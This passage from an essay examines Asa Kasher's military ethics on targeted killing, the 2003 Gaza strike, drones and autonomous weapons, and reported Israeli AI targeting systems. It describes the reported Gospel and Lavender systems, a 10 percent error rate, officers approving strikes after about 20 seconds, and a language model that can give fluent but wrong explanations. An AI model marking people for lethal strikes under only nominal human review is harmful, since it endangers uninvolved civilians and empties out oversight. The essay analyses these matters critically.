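- The court put a heavy burden of proof on the army. Kasher and Yadlin's half-year presumption of continued involvement makes it lighter.
- Kasher and Yadlin's principles do not require an independent investigation after a killing.

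Kasher and the court also differ on soldiers' safety. The judges excused the army from attempting an arrest when the risk to soldiers would be too great, which implies that soldiers must accept some risk. When the interviewer asked whether soldiers had to accept danger to arrest a terrorist, Kasher answered "No". In his 2022 essay he is closer to the court, writing that capture is better if it does not endanger "a large number" of soldiers or agents. He uses this to explain why, for a time, Israel carried out frequent targeted killings in Gaza but none in the parts of the West Bank under the Palestinian Authority. A raid into Gaza's crowded streets would probably have killed many soldiers and neighbours, so an air strike meant fewer deaths on both sides.

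Kasher also conceded that the judges had never mentioned the priority he gave to a state's own citizens, and added that they had not challenged it either. Their silence is weak support, because a court does not adopt a principle by saying nothing about it. The government could not have relied on the judgment to defend that priority.

### The strike of September 2003

On 6 September 2003 Israeli intelligence learned that eight Hamas leaders were meeting in a private house in a crowded part of Gaza City, on a day when children were out of school. They included Ahmed Yassin, the movement's spiritual leader, and Ismail Haniyeh, later the Palestinian prime minister. Avi Dichter, the head of Shin Bet, wanted to use a heavy bomb and warned that more Israelis would die if Israel missed the chance. According to The Forward's *Hawks and Doves*, Yaalon wanted to call the operation off and did not believe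 Israel could win by killing terrorists one after another.

Yadlin said that killing everyone in the house would have taken a 2,000-pound bomb, and that criticism after Shehada's death kept Israel from approving one. He dated the meeting to August 2002 and counted 16 leaders. An F-16 dropped a quarter-ton bomb instead. Harel and Regular (2003), in *Hamas's Yassin Survives Gaza Strike*, reported that the lighter bomb was a precaution against bringing down the whole building, and that intelligence had apparently placed the meeting on the third floor. The bomb destroyed that floor, but the leaders were eating lunch on the ground floor and ran out alive. The host's wife and four children survived on the second floor. The New York Sun reported that two Hamas men, including Yassin, and 12 neighbours were injured.

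The committee was still at work in 2003, so the doctrine can only be used to judge the decision in hindsight. The military benefit was high by most of the doctrine's measures. The leaders had great influence over future attacks, killing them together would have left few people able to replace them, and such a meeting might not happen again. Any guest with purely political duties would not have been a legitimate target, but according to the intelligence, the men had met to plan attacks.

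The doctrine requires postponement only when all the benefits are low, so calling off the strike would have been hard to justify. Yaalon's long-term doubts would not have been decisive, because under the doctrine an urgent need to save lives takes precedence over later dangers.

Surprisingly, one of the doctrine's conditions favors the heavy bomb. It requires that every alternative expose Israelis to greater danger, and a small bomb that may miss leaves them in more danger than a large one that cannot. Read literally, this condition rules out the small bomb unless the large one is already excluded as disproportionate, so the whole decision depends on proportionality.

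That judgment could be close. Suppose, using invented figures, that killing the leaders would save 50 Israelis. The heavy bomb is certain to succeed and kills 15 bystanders, while the light one has an 80 percent chance of success and kills two. The heavy bomb then saves ten more Israelis on average but kills 13 more bystanders. A commander who counted all lives equally would choose the light bomb, while one who followed Kasher and Yadlin's order of duties might choose the heavy one. Kasher and Yadlin do not say how many foreigners' deaths one citizen's life outweighs.

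In 2006 Kasher described what was probably the same case, and he thought the restraint had been a mistake. He recalled that seven Hamas men were in a residential building and that Israel fired a missile through a window into the wrong room. He then asked how many Israelis had died "because we were compassionate with the neighbors". But if the missile hit the wrong room, as he said, the failure was at least as much one of intelligence as of compassion. Kasher's own standard judges commanders by what they could expect beforehand, so the leaders' escape does not prove that the smaller bomb was the wrong choice. Yaalon said three years later that he still did not know whether he had been right.

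### Kasher's case for drones

In the same 2006 interview, Kasher listed what planners consider in order to spare bystanders: the type of bomb or missile, the angle, the time of day, and whether to fire from a helicopter or a drone. By 2016 he was recommending drones more warmly. He told Arkin that a remotely piloted aircraft removes the danger to the pilot and gives its operator a better view of the target area. Observation is "slower and more thorough", he said, and the operator can be more sensitive to the risk of collateral damage. He also approved of President Obama's decision to authorise drone attacks. He reasoned that a supreme commander has a duty to protect his troops.

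Better observation helps bystanders only if someone is willing to call off the attack. Arkin's article offers some evidence that this happens. One Israeli squadron aborted 20 percent of its missions in the 2014 Gaza war because its pilots saw too many uninvolved people near the targets.

Kasher's two kinds of benefit usually go together but can conflict, a problem he had addressed three years earlier. In *Distinguishing Drones*, published in a collection edited by the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser, Kasher and Plaw (2013) debated, among other questions, whether an army may use drones to lower the risk to its soldiers if more civilians die as a result. According to *Killing by Remote Control*, van der Linden's (2015) review of the collection, Kasher said yes and complained that international humanitarian law has a "civilarian" bias. The word presumably means that the law gives too much weight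 to civilians' safety and too little to soldiers'.

According to *Drones in Theory and in Practice*, in the Toronto Review of Books, most philosophers think drones give no reason to change one's view of killing in war, and Kasher is an exception because he rejects the usual rule against shifting risk onto civilians. But Kasher had rejected that rule for ordinary infantry in 2005, long before this debate. His view of drones follows from his view of soldiers and does not require drones to be morally special.

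A hostile review, Drone Wars UK's *Killing by Remote Control*, quotes him more fully. It quotes him as writing that people who object to drones while ignoring the operators' lives they save show "disrespect for the human life and dignity of people in military uniform". This is partly fair, since a critic who ignored soldiers' deaths would be making a mistake. He also wrote that terrorists' neighbours are not defenceless, because they have "rendered themselves human shields". That is much harder to accept. The four children on the second floor in 2003 had not made themselves human shields, and it was their father who had invited the guests. Kasher's own doctrine classes such people as uninvolved, and in 2022 he wrote of noncombatants who have "the misfortune of being terrorists' neighbors". If living near terrorists is a misfortune, it cannot be a reason to protect these people less.

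Two of the three reviews discuss figures from a chapter that the political scientist Avery Plaw wrote alone for the same book, but none sets out his objections to Kasher. Plaw compared four databases of American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2011. On average, the highest count gave about 24 civilians killed for every 100 militants and the lowest about four, and all four showed the proportion falling. Plaw concluded that the strikes had been proportionate. Van der Linden objects that he left out the wounded and people traumatised by the constant presence of drones overhead, and that many doubt whether Pakistan was a war zone. Drone Wars UK also cites a study that found that drone strikes killed ten times as many civilians as strikes by crewed aircraft.

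Plaw's figures would help Kasher if they hold up, but they would also make his complaint about the law less important. Even by the highest count, civilians made up about 19 percent of those killed by drones. Arkin, who names no source, puts the share at 46 percent for the Pakistani army's ground raids on militant strongholds. The fighting and the methods of counting probably differed, so the comparison is rough. But if drones kill fewer civilians than raids do, an army can protect both its soldiers and nearby civilians without having to decide whose lives come first.

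### A raid or a drone strike

The hard case is one in which the drone is worse for civilians. In an invented example, an Israeli commander has found a bomb-maker in an area outside Israel's effective control. A ground raid would probably kill two soldiers and one civilian, while a drone strike would kill no soldiers but probably three civilians. Either would certainly stop the bomb-maker, and the civilians have nothing to do with terror.

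Besides the bomb-maker, three soldiers would die in a raid or three civilians in a drone strike. Kasher gives soldiers' lives priority over those of uninvolved foreigners outside Israel's control, so he would choose the drone, provided that three civilian deaths are proportionate to the value of stopping the bomb-maker. He would make the same choice if the raid threatened only one soldier, or if the strike would kill five civilians and still be proportionate.

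Walzer and Margalit would have the commander treat the three civilians as if they were Israelis. Kasher ranks Israeli citizens who are not fighting above Israeli soldiers, so he would have to prefer the raid if the people in the house were Israelis. Under Walzer and Margalit's rule, Israel should therefore also prefer the raid when they are Palestinians. Walzer might still hesitate, because he asks soldiers to accept "some risk", and two probable deaths are a good deal more than that. If the raid carried a one in ten chance of losing a single soldier, Walzer would have little reason to hesitate, but Kasher would still prefer the drone under his ranking.

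Now suppose the army has a ground robot that can do the soldiers' job. The robot would probably kill one civilian and the drone three, and neither option endangers a soldier. Kasher's priority for soldiers no longer separates the options, and his requirement to minimise collateral damage favours the robot. The commander could not defend the drone strike by saying that soldiers would have died in a raid, because the robot can go in their place. Kasher's order of duties ranks people, so the loss of a robot matters only if it would leave citizens less safe later. Kasher has not made this argument, but it follows from his premises that an army with no soldiers at risk should fly lower, wait longer and use smaller warheads than he would ask of soldiers.

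If the robot is slow and the bomb-maker may escape, the danger to the state's own citizens could still justify using the faster drone. The strike of September 2003 was close to this situation. The F-16 released its bomb from 10,000 feet, and a heavier bomb would not have made its crew any safer, so the choice was between protecting Israeli citizens and sparing Palestinian neighbours. The Jerusalem Post interviewer asked Kasher whether a targeted killing could be morally acceptable in theory even if it killed more Palestinian civilians than the terrorist would have killed Israelis. He said "Yes", and added that in practice most strikes killed no more than a few bystanders. His answer did not depend on protecting soldiers, so it also covers unmanned weapons. It is harder to apply to them, though, because a drone that can circle for hours will often give the commander a later chance to kill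 the bomb-maker away from his neighbours.

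## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting and responsibility, 2016–2026

In December 2016 Kasher proposed developing a program that would abort a drone's mission when it recognised children or other uninvolved people entering the target area. He told Arkin, who was writing for the magazine Israel Defense, that if a yellow school bus stops beside a rocket store, the program should call off the attack, because the store "will not go anywhere". He wanted the program to take into account the same things a person would.

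### Software that stops a strike

The proposal is strongest in the rocket store example, because delaying the attack does little harm. If the program aborts because it mistakes a lorry for a school bus, the army loses an hour, whereas a similar mistake by a program that starts attacks kills someone. An error rate that is acceptable in a program that can only abort may therefore be intolerable in one that fires. In Kasher's example, a person has chosen the target and loaded its details into the drone, so the example does not support letting a computer open fire.

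Waiting can sometimes endanger people. If a crew beside the store were about to launch a rocket at an Israeli town, Kasher would presumably want the commander to be able to override the program. His doctrine also permits proportionate harm to bystanders, so a program that followed it could not abort every time a child appeared. It would have to estimate how many people the strike would kill and how important the store was, and a camera cannot show the store's importance. A program that always aborted when it detected a child would be stricter than the doctrine but much easier to build and test.

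Choosing a legitimate target is also harder than recognising a child. A camera can often distinguish a child from an adult, but it cannot distinguish a shopkeeper who lends crucial funds to bombers from any other shopkeeper. At least five of the doctrine's nine kinds of legitimate target, from suppliers to those who set policy, look like everyone else. A weapon that chose among them would need intelligence about what people had done, and its choices would be no more reliable than that intelligence.

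### The burden of proof

Kasher's argument about the human in the loop comes from an earlier article, which Arkin quotes but does not name. The article may be the 2013 exchange between Kasher and Plaw, which also concerned unmanned weapons, but that is a guess.

In the article, Kasher said that people who believe a human operator must take part when lives are at stake have to prove that a person "might err less than computers" and is better at finding and correcting errors. He assumed that advanced systems, with or without an operator, have built-in ways of correcting errors, so he saw "no reason to assume" that either kind was superior.

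This last step weakens his demand for proof. If there is no reason to prefer keeping the human or removing him, those who want to remove him have as much to prove as those who want to keep him. The burden of proof would normally fall on whoever proposes the change, especially when mistakes kill people.

Kasher could reply that human soldiers have a poor record and deserve no special deference. Siboni and Eshpar report the argument that machines do not fear death or want revenge for a friend, and that programmers can make them hold fire when in doubt. Statman, in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, argued that the new weapons are overall a significant moral advance. These are good reasons to hope for fewer errors, but Kasher's test depends on whether humans or machines actually err less, which only measurements could show.

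Kasher's test also treats the human and the computer as alternatives, when an army can use both. Suppose a program wrongly approves ten strikes in every hundred, and an officer who checks its work catches eight of them, leaving two. Even an officer who would make more mistakes than the program if he worked alone can be worth having, as long as he catches some of its mistakes. This is probably the best answer to Kasher, but it depends on the officer really checking the program's work.

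### Mines, bullets and blame

Kasher also argues that whoever lays a mine or fires a bullet is responsible when it kills someone, and that a remotely piloted aircraft is no different. FindLaw's *When Machines Kill* makes the same point about a bullet and an American drone, whose operator in Virginia watches the target and decides to fire. But it treats robots that make their own decisions as a different scenario.

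Siboni and Eshpar put the mine at the automatic end of a scale, because it explodes under pressure and "cannot tell what sets it off". More sophisticated mines respond only to a certain weight, magnetism or conductivity. A future system might use several sensors to recognise military targets entering an area and attack them with little or no supervision. Siboni and Eshpar say that weapons move along this scale largely because of the need to distinguish better between targets. As they do, Kasher's comparison with mines fits them less well. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, thinks the debate gets interesting where a weapon is more than "merely a complex sort of landmine" but does not need human-like intelligence.

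In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow had illustrated the problem with an imagined case. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge. But in this case the programmers may have warned that the aircraft could act unpredictably, the commander did not choose this target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. This is a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

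Kasher could partly reply with the example of a landmine. A man who buries one in a footpath does not know who will step on it, and his ignorance is part of what makes him culpable. An officer who sends a weapon into a crowded town without being able to predict what it will do is culpable in the same way.

The responsibility gap remains even when everyone has taken proper care. For example, tests might show that a weapon fails to recognize one surrender in 100,000. The engineers disclose this, and the commander uses the weapon only against tanks in an empty desert, but one day it kills a crew that is surrendering. "There is always a person responsible" is still true in the sense that someone deployed the weapon and owes an explanation, but not in the sense that someone deserves the blame.

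The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such cases can arise but deny that they rule the weapons out. They hold that a robot's lethal malfunction can be permissible if the risk of it was fairly imposed. Similarly, if a well-built bridge collapses in a freak flood and kills people, nobody is at fault and it was not wrong to build the bridge. They add that there is a public responsibility to regulate how such robots are designed and made.

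Their answer would serve Kasher better than his own, because it does not require someone to be at fault for every death. It would also revive his dispute with Walzer, since the two would disagree about whether it is fair for a robot to protect soldiers by endangering people nearby.

On Kasher's account, whoever lays a minefield is responsible for what it does. Robert Aumann, an Israeli Nobel laureate in economics, drew nearly the opposite lesson from mines. *In a Place Where There Are No People* (Boumendil, 2016), an article in an IDF journal, quotes his proposal for a weapon that would automatically fire back at the source of any rocket from Gaza. Aumann said that the world calls Israelis murderers when humans control the weapon, but that without human control, Hamas might as well be forcing its own women and children through a minefield. By Kasher's reasoning, those who switched on the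 weapon would be responsible for the children it killed, whatever Hamas had also done.

In practice, the wrong person may take the blame. The Jerusalem Post warns that the soldier in the field, the last person in the chain, may become a "moral crumple zone", like the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Kasher's formula does not specify which person is responsible, and an army could satisfy it by punishing the operator. In *Normative Consequences of Operating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2022 Israeli study, Gal expects that operator to be a junior officer in most cases, or even a conscript sergeant.

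### Israel and the human in the loop

Pnina Sharvit-Baruch told Arkin that autonomous systems would be legal if they upheld distinction and proportionality, provided a human stayed in the loop. She did not explain why software that met both requirements would still need a human. A possible reason is that commanders can reasonably disagree about how much harm is "excessive", and a person can be made to defend their judgment. She preferred restrictions on use to a complete ban, which she doubted would work because democracies might comply while other states did not.

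Arkin's article concludes that the time has not yet come to let a fully autonomous vehicle make decisions about human lives. This is the magazine's conclusion rather than a statement by Kasher, and it is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof he had set.

Gal found no official Israeli policy that puts ethical limits on developing or using autonomous weapons. He contrasts this with France, where the defence ministry's ethics committee called fully autonomous weapons "ethically unacceptable" in 2021. The committee accepted partly autonomous weapons on conditions, including that they cannot give themselves new orders. Israel had told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that such weapons might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The United Nations had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, as The Jerusalem Post notes, before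 governments meeting in Geneva decided in November 2026 to start drafting rules on them.

Gal also doubts that the IDF code can guide an operator who must decide whether to let a weapon continue its attack. The code limits the risks soldiers should take, which might be a reason to send a robot, but it also gives importance to human life, which might rule out letting a machine decide to kill.

Keeping a person in the loop may not guarantee human control. Boumendil, a lieutenant colonel, quotes a ground forces officer who promised that the IDF, as a moral army, would always have a person in the loop in the coming decade. But Boumendil treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and thinks that the load of information and the pace of missions may push people aside without anyone deciding to do so.

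### Gospel and Lavender

Something like this may have happened in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel and Lavender are AI systems that propose targets and leave the decision to attack to humans. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites. In *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, Kozlovski (2024) recounts journalist Yuval Abraham's report in +972 Magazine that Gospel enabled the IDF to produce 100 new bombing targets a day.

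In April 2024 Abraham reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Meyer (2024) covered the report for Fortune in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*.

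The IDF denied most of this. It said it uses no artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts examine each target independently and officers assess proportionality for each strike. Defenders of the army describe a "target room" where lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggestions before a commander decides.

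Elliott (2024) tried to reconcile the opposing accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*. They may conflict less than they seem to, because a database can rank people by how suspicious they are, and a 20-second look at a name is a kind of check. Much then depends on what the check involved. Serhan (2024) wrote in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* that Israeli officers reported sometimes deferring to the programs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the IDF had used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

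Kasher has made no known public statement about either system, in Hebrew or English. Both systems would, at least formally, satisfy the people he argued against in 2016, because a person approves each attack. Whether they would satisfy his own doctrine can only be inferred.

### The doctrine and a list of 37,000 people

If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Kasher and Yadlin's standard of "reliable, updated and convincing" evidence does not require certainty, so a 90 percent chance that a man was correctly marked might meet it, if that figure held for him individually.

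An average error rate for the whole list does not show how the rate varies within it. Suppose 30,000 of the names were 96 percent certain. Those names would include 1,200 mistakes, and the other 2,500 mistakes would fall among the remaining 7,000 names, so more than a third of them would be wrong. An officer who sees only that Lavender has marked a man cannot tell which group the man is in.

The number of wrongly marked people may also be higher by the doctrine's standard. Abraham's sources counted people with a loose connection to militant groups, or none, as errors. Kasher and Yadlin also protect some actual members, such as a political leader who has no part in decisions about attacks. Kasher might answer that every member of Hamas's military wing is a combatant in open war, which would narrow the difference between the two counts.

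The doctrine's half-year presumption of continued involvement does not justify such a strike, because officers first need good evidence that the man was involved at all. The presumption also requires them to search for contrary evidence, and twenty seconds is far too short for that. Nor does it allow strikes that endanger bystanders, as a strike on a man at home with his family would.

Kasher and Yadlin also expect professional understanding from those who fight terror, which reasonably implies that an officer who approves a killing should know why the target is on the list. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name and worked eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 in 26 days, but would learn almost nothing about any of them. Checking that the target is a man detects a mistake only when the system has marked a woman.

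Software that gives reasons could help officers judge the evidence against a suspect, or it could mislead them. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes a language model, similar to ChatGPT, that an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly trained on Palestinians' intercepted conversations. An officer could ask such a model why a man is suspect. But language models can write fluent explanations that are wrong, so the evidence might become more convincing without becoming more reliable.

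The threshold in the rules for acting under doubt (B.4) applies to the probability of an attack. Lavender's 90 percent is the probability that a man belongs to an armed group, so the threshold does not justify treating a man who is 90 percent likely to be a militant as one for certain.

If a marked man is 90 percent likely to be involved, and an involved man of his rank has a 2 percent chance of making possible an attack that kills ten Israelis, the probability of the threat is 1.8 percent. Killing him would then save 0.18 lives on average. Officers may treat the attack as certain and count all ten deaths if the threshold for such an attack is 1 percent, but not if it is 5 percent. In either case, there is still a one in ten chance that the man is innocent, which officers may not ignore under B.4.

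Below the threshold the doctrine is less reassuring, because officers must then follow the maximin principle and compare worst outcomes. The worst outcome of waiting is ten dead citizens, and the worst outcome of bombing the man's home is some dead neighbours, whom the doctrine ranks below citizens. Taken alone, this rule would favour bombing nearly everyone on the list.

The doctrine's rules of thumb for proportionality weigh against a strike when its benefit is small or unlikely. If officers weighed the average benefit, a strike that killed 15 neighbours to save 0.18 Israeli lives on average would be proportionate only if one Israeli life outweighed more than 80 neighbours' lives. Kasher ranks Israeli citizens first, but he has never proposed a ratio close to that.

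Kasher could still return to his 2016 question and ask how often human analysts err. If they also wrongly marked one person in ten, Lavender would be no worse by his test. But at that rate, analysts who could compile only 500 names would wrongly mark 50 people, while Lavender wrongly marked 3,700. Lavender would also have found 33,300 real militants, compared with the analysts' 450. If officers checked the names seriously and caught eight in ten of Lavender's errors, they would cut the number of people wrongly marked to 740.

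Kasher's remarks about mines imply that Lavender itself would bear no responsibility for those people. One of Abraham's sources said that the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Whoever set that threshold had decided, before any officer looked at a name, roughly how many innocent people would be on the list.
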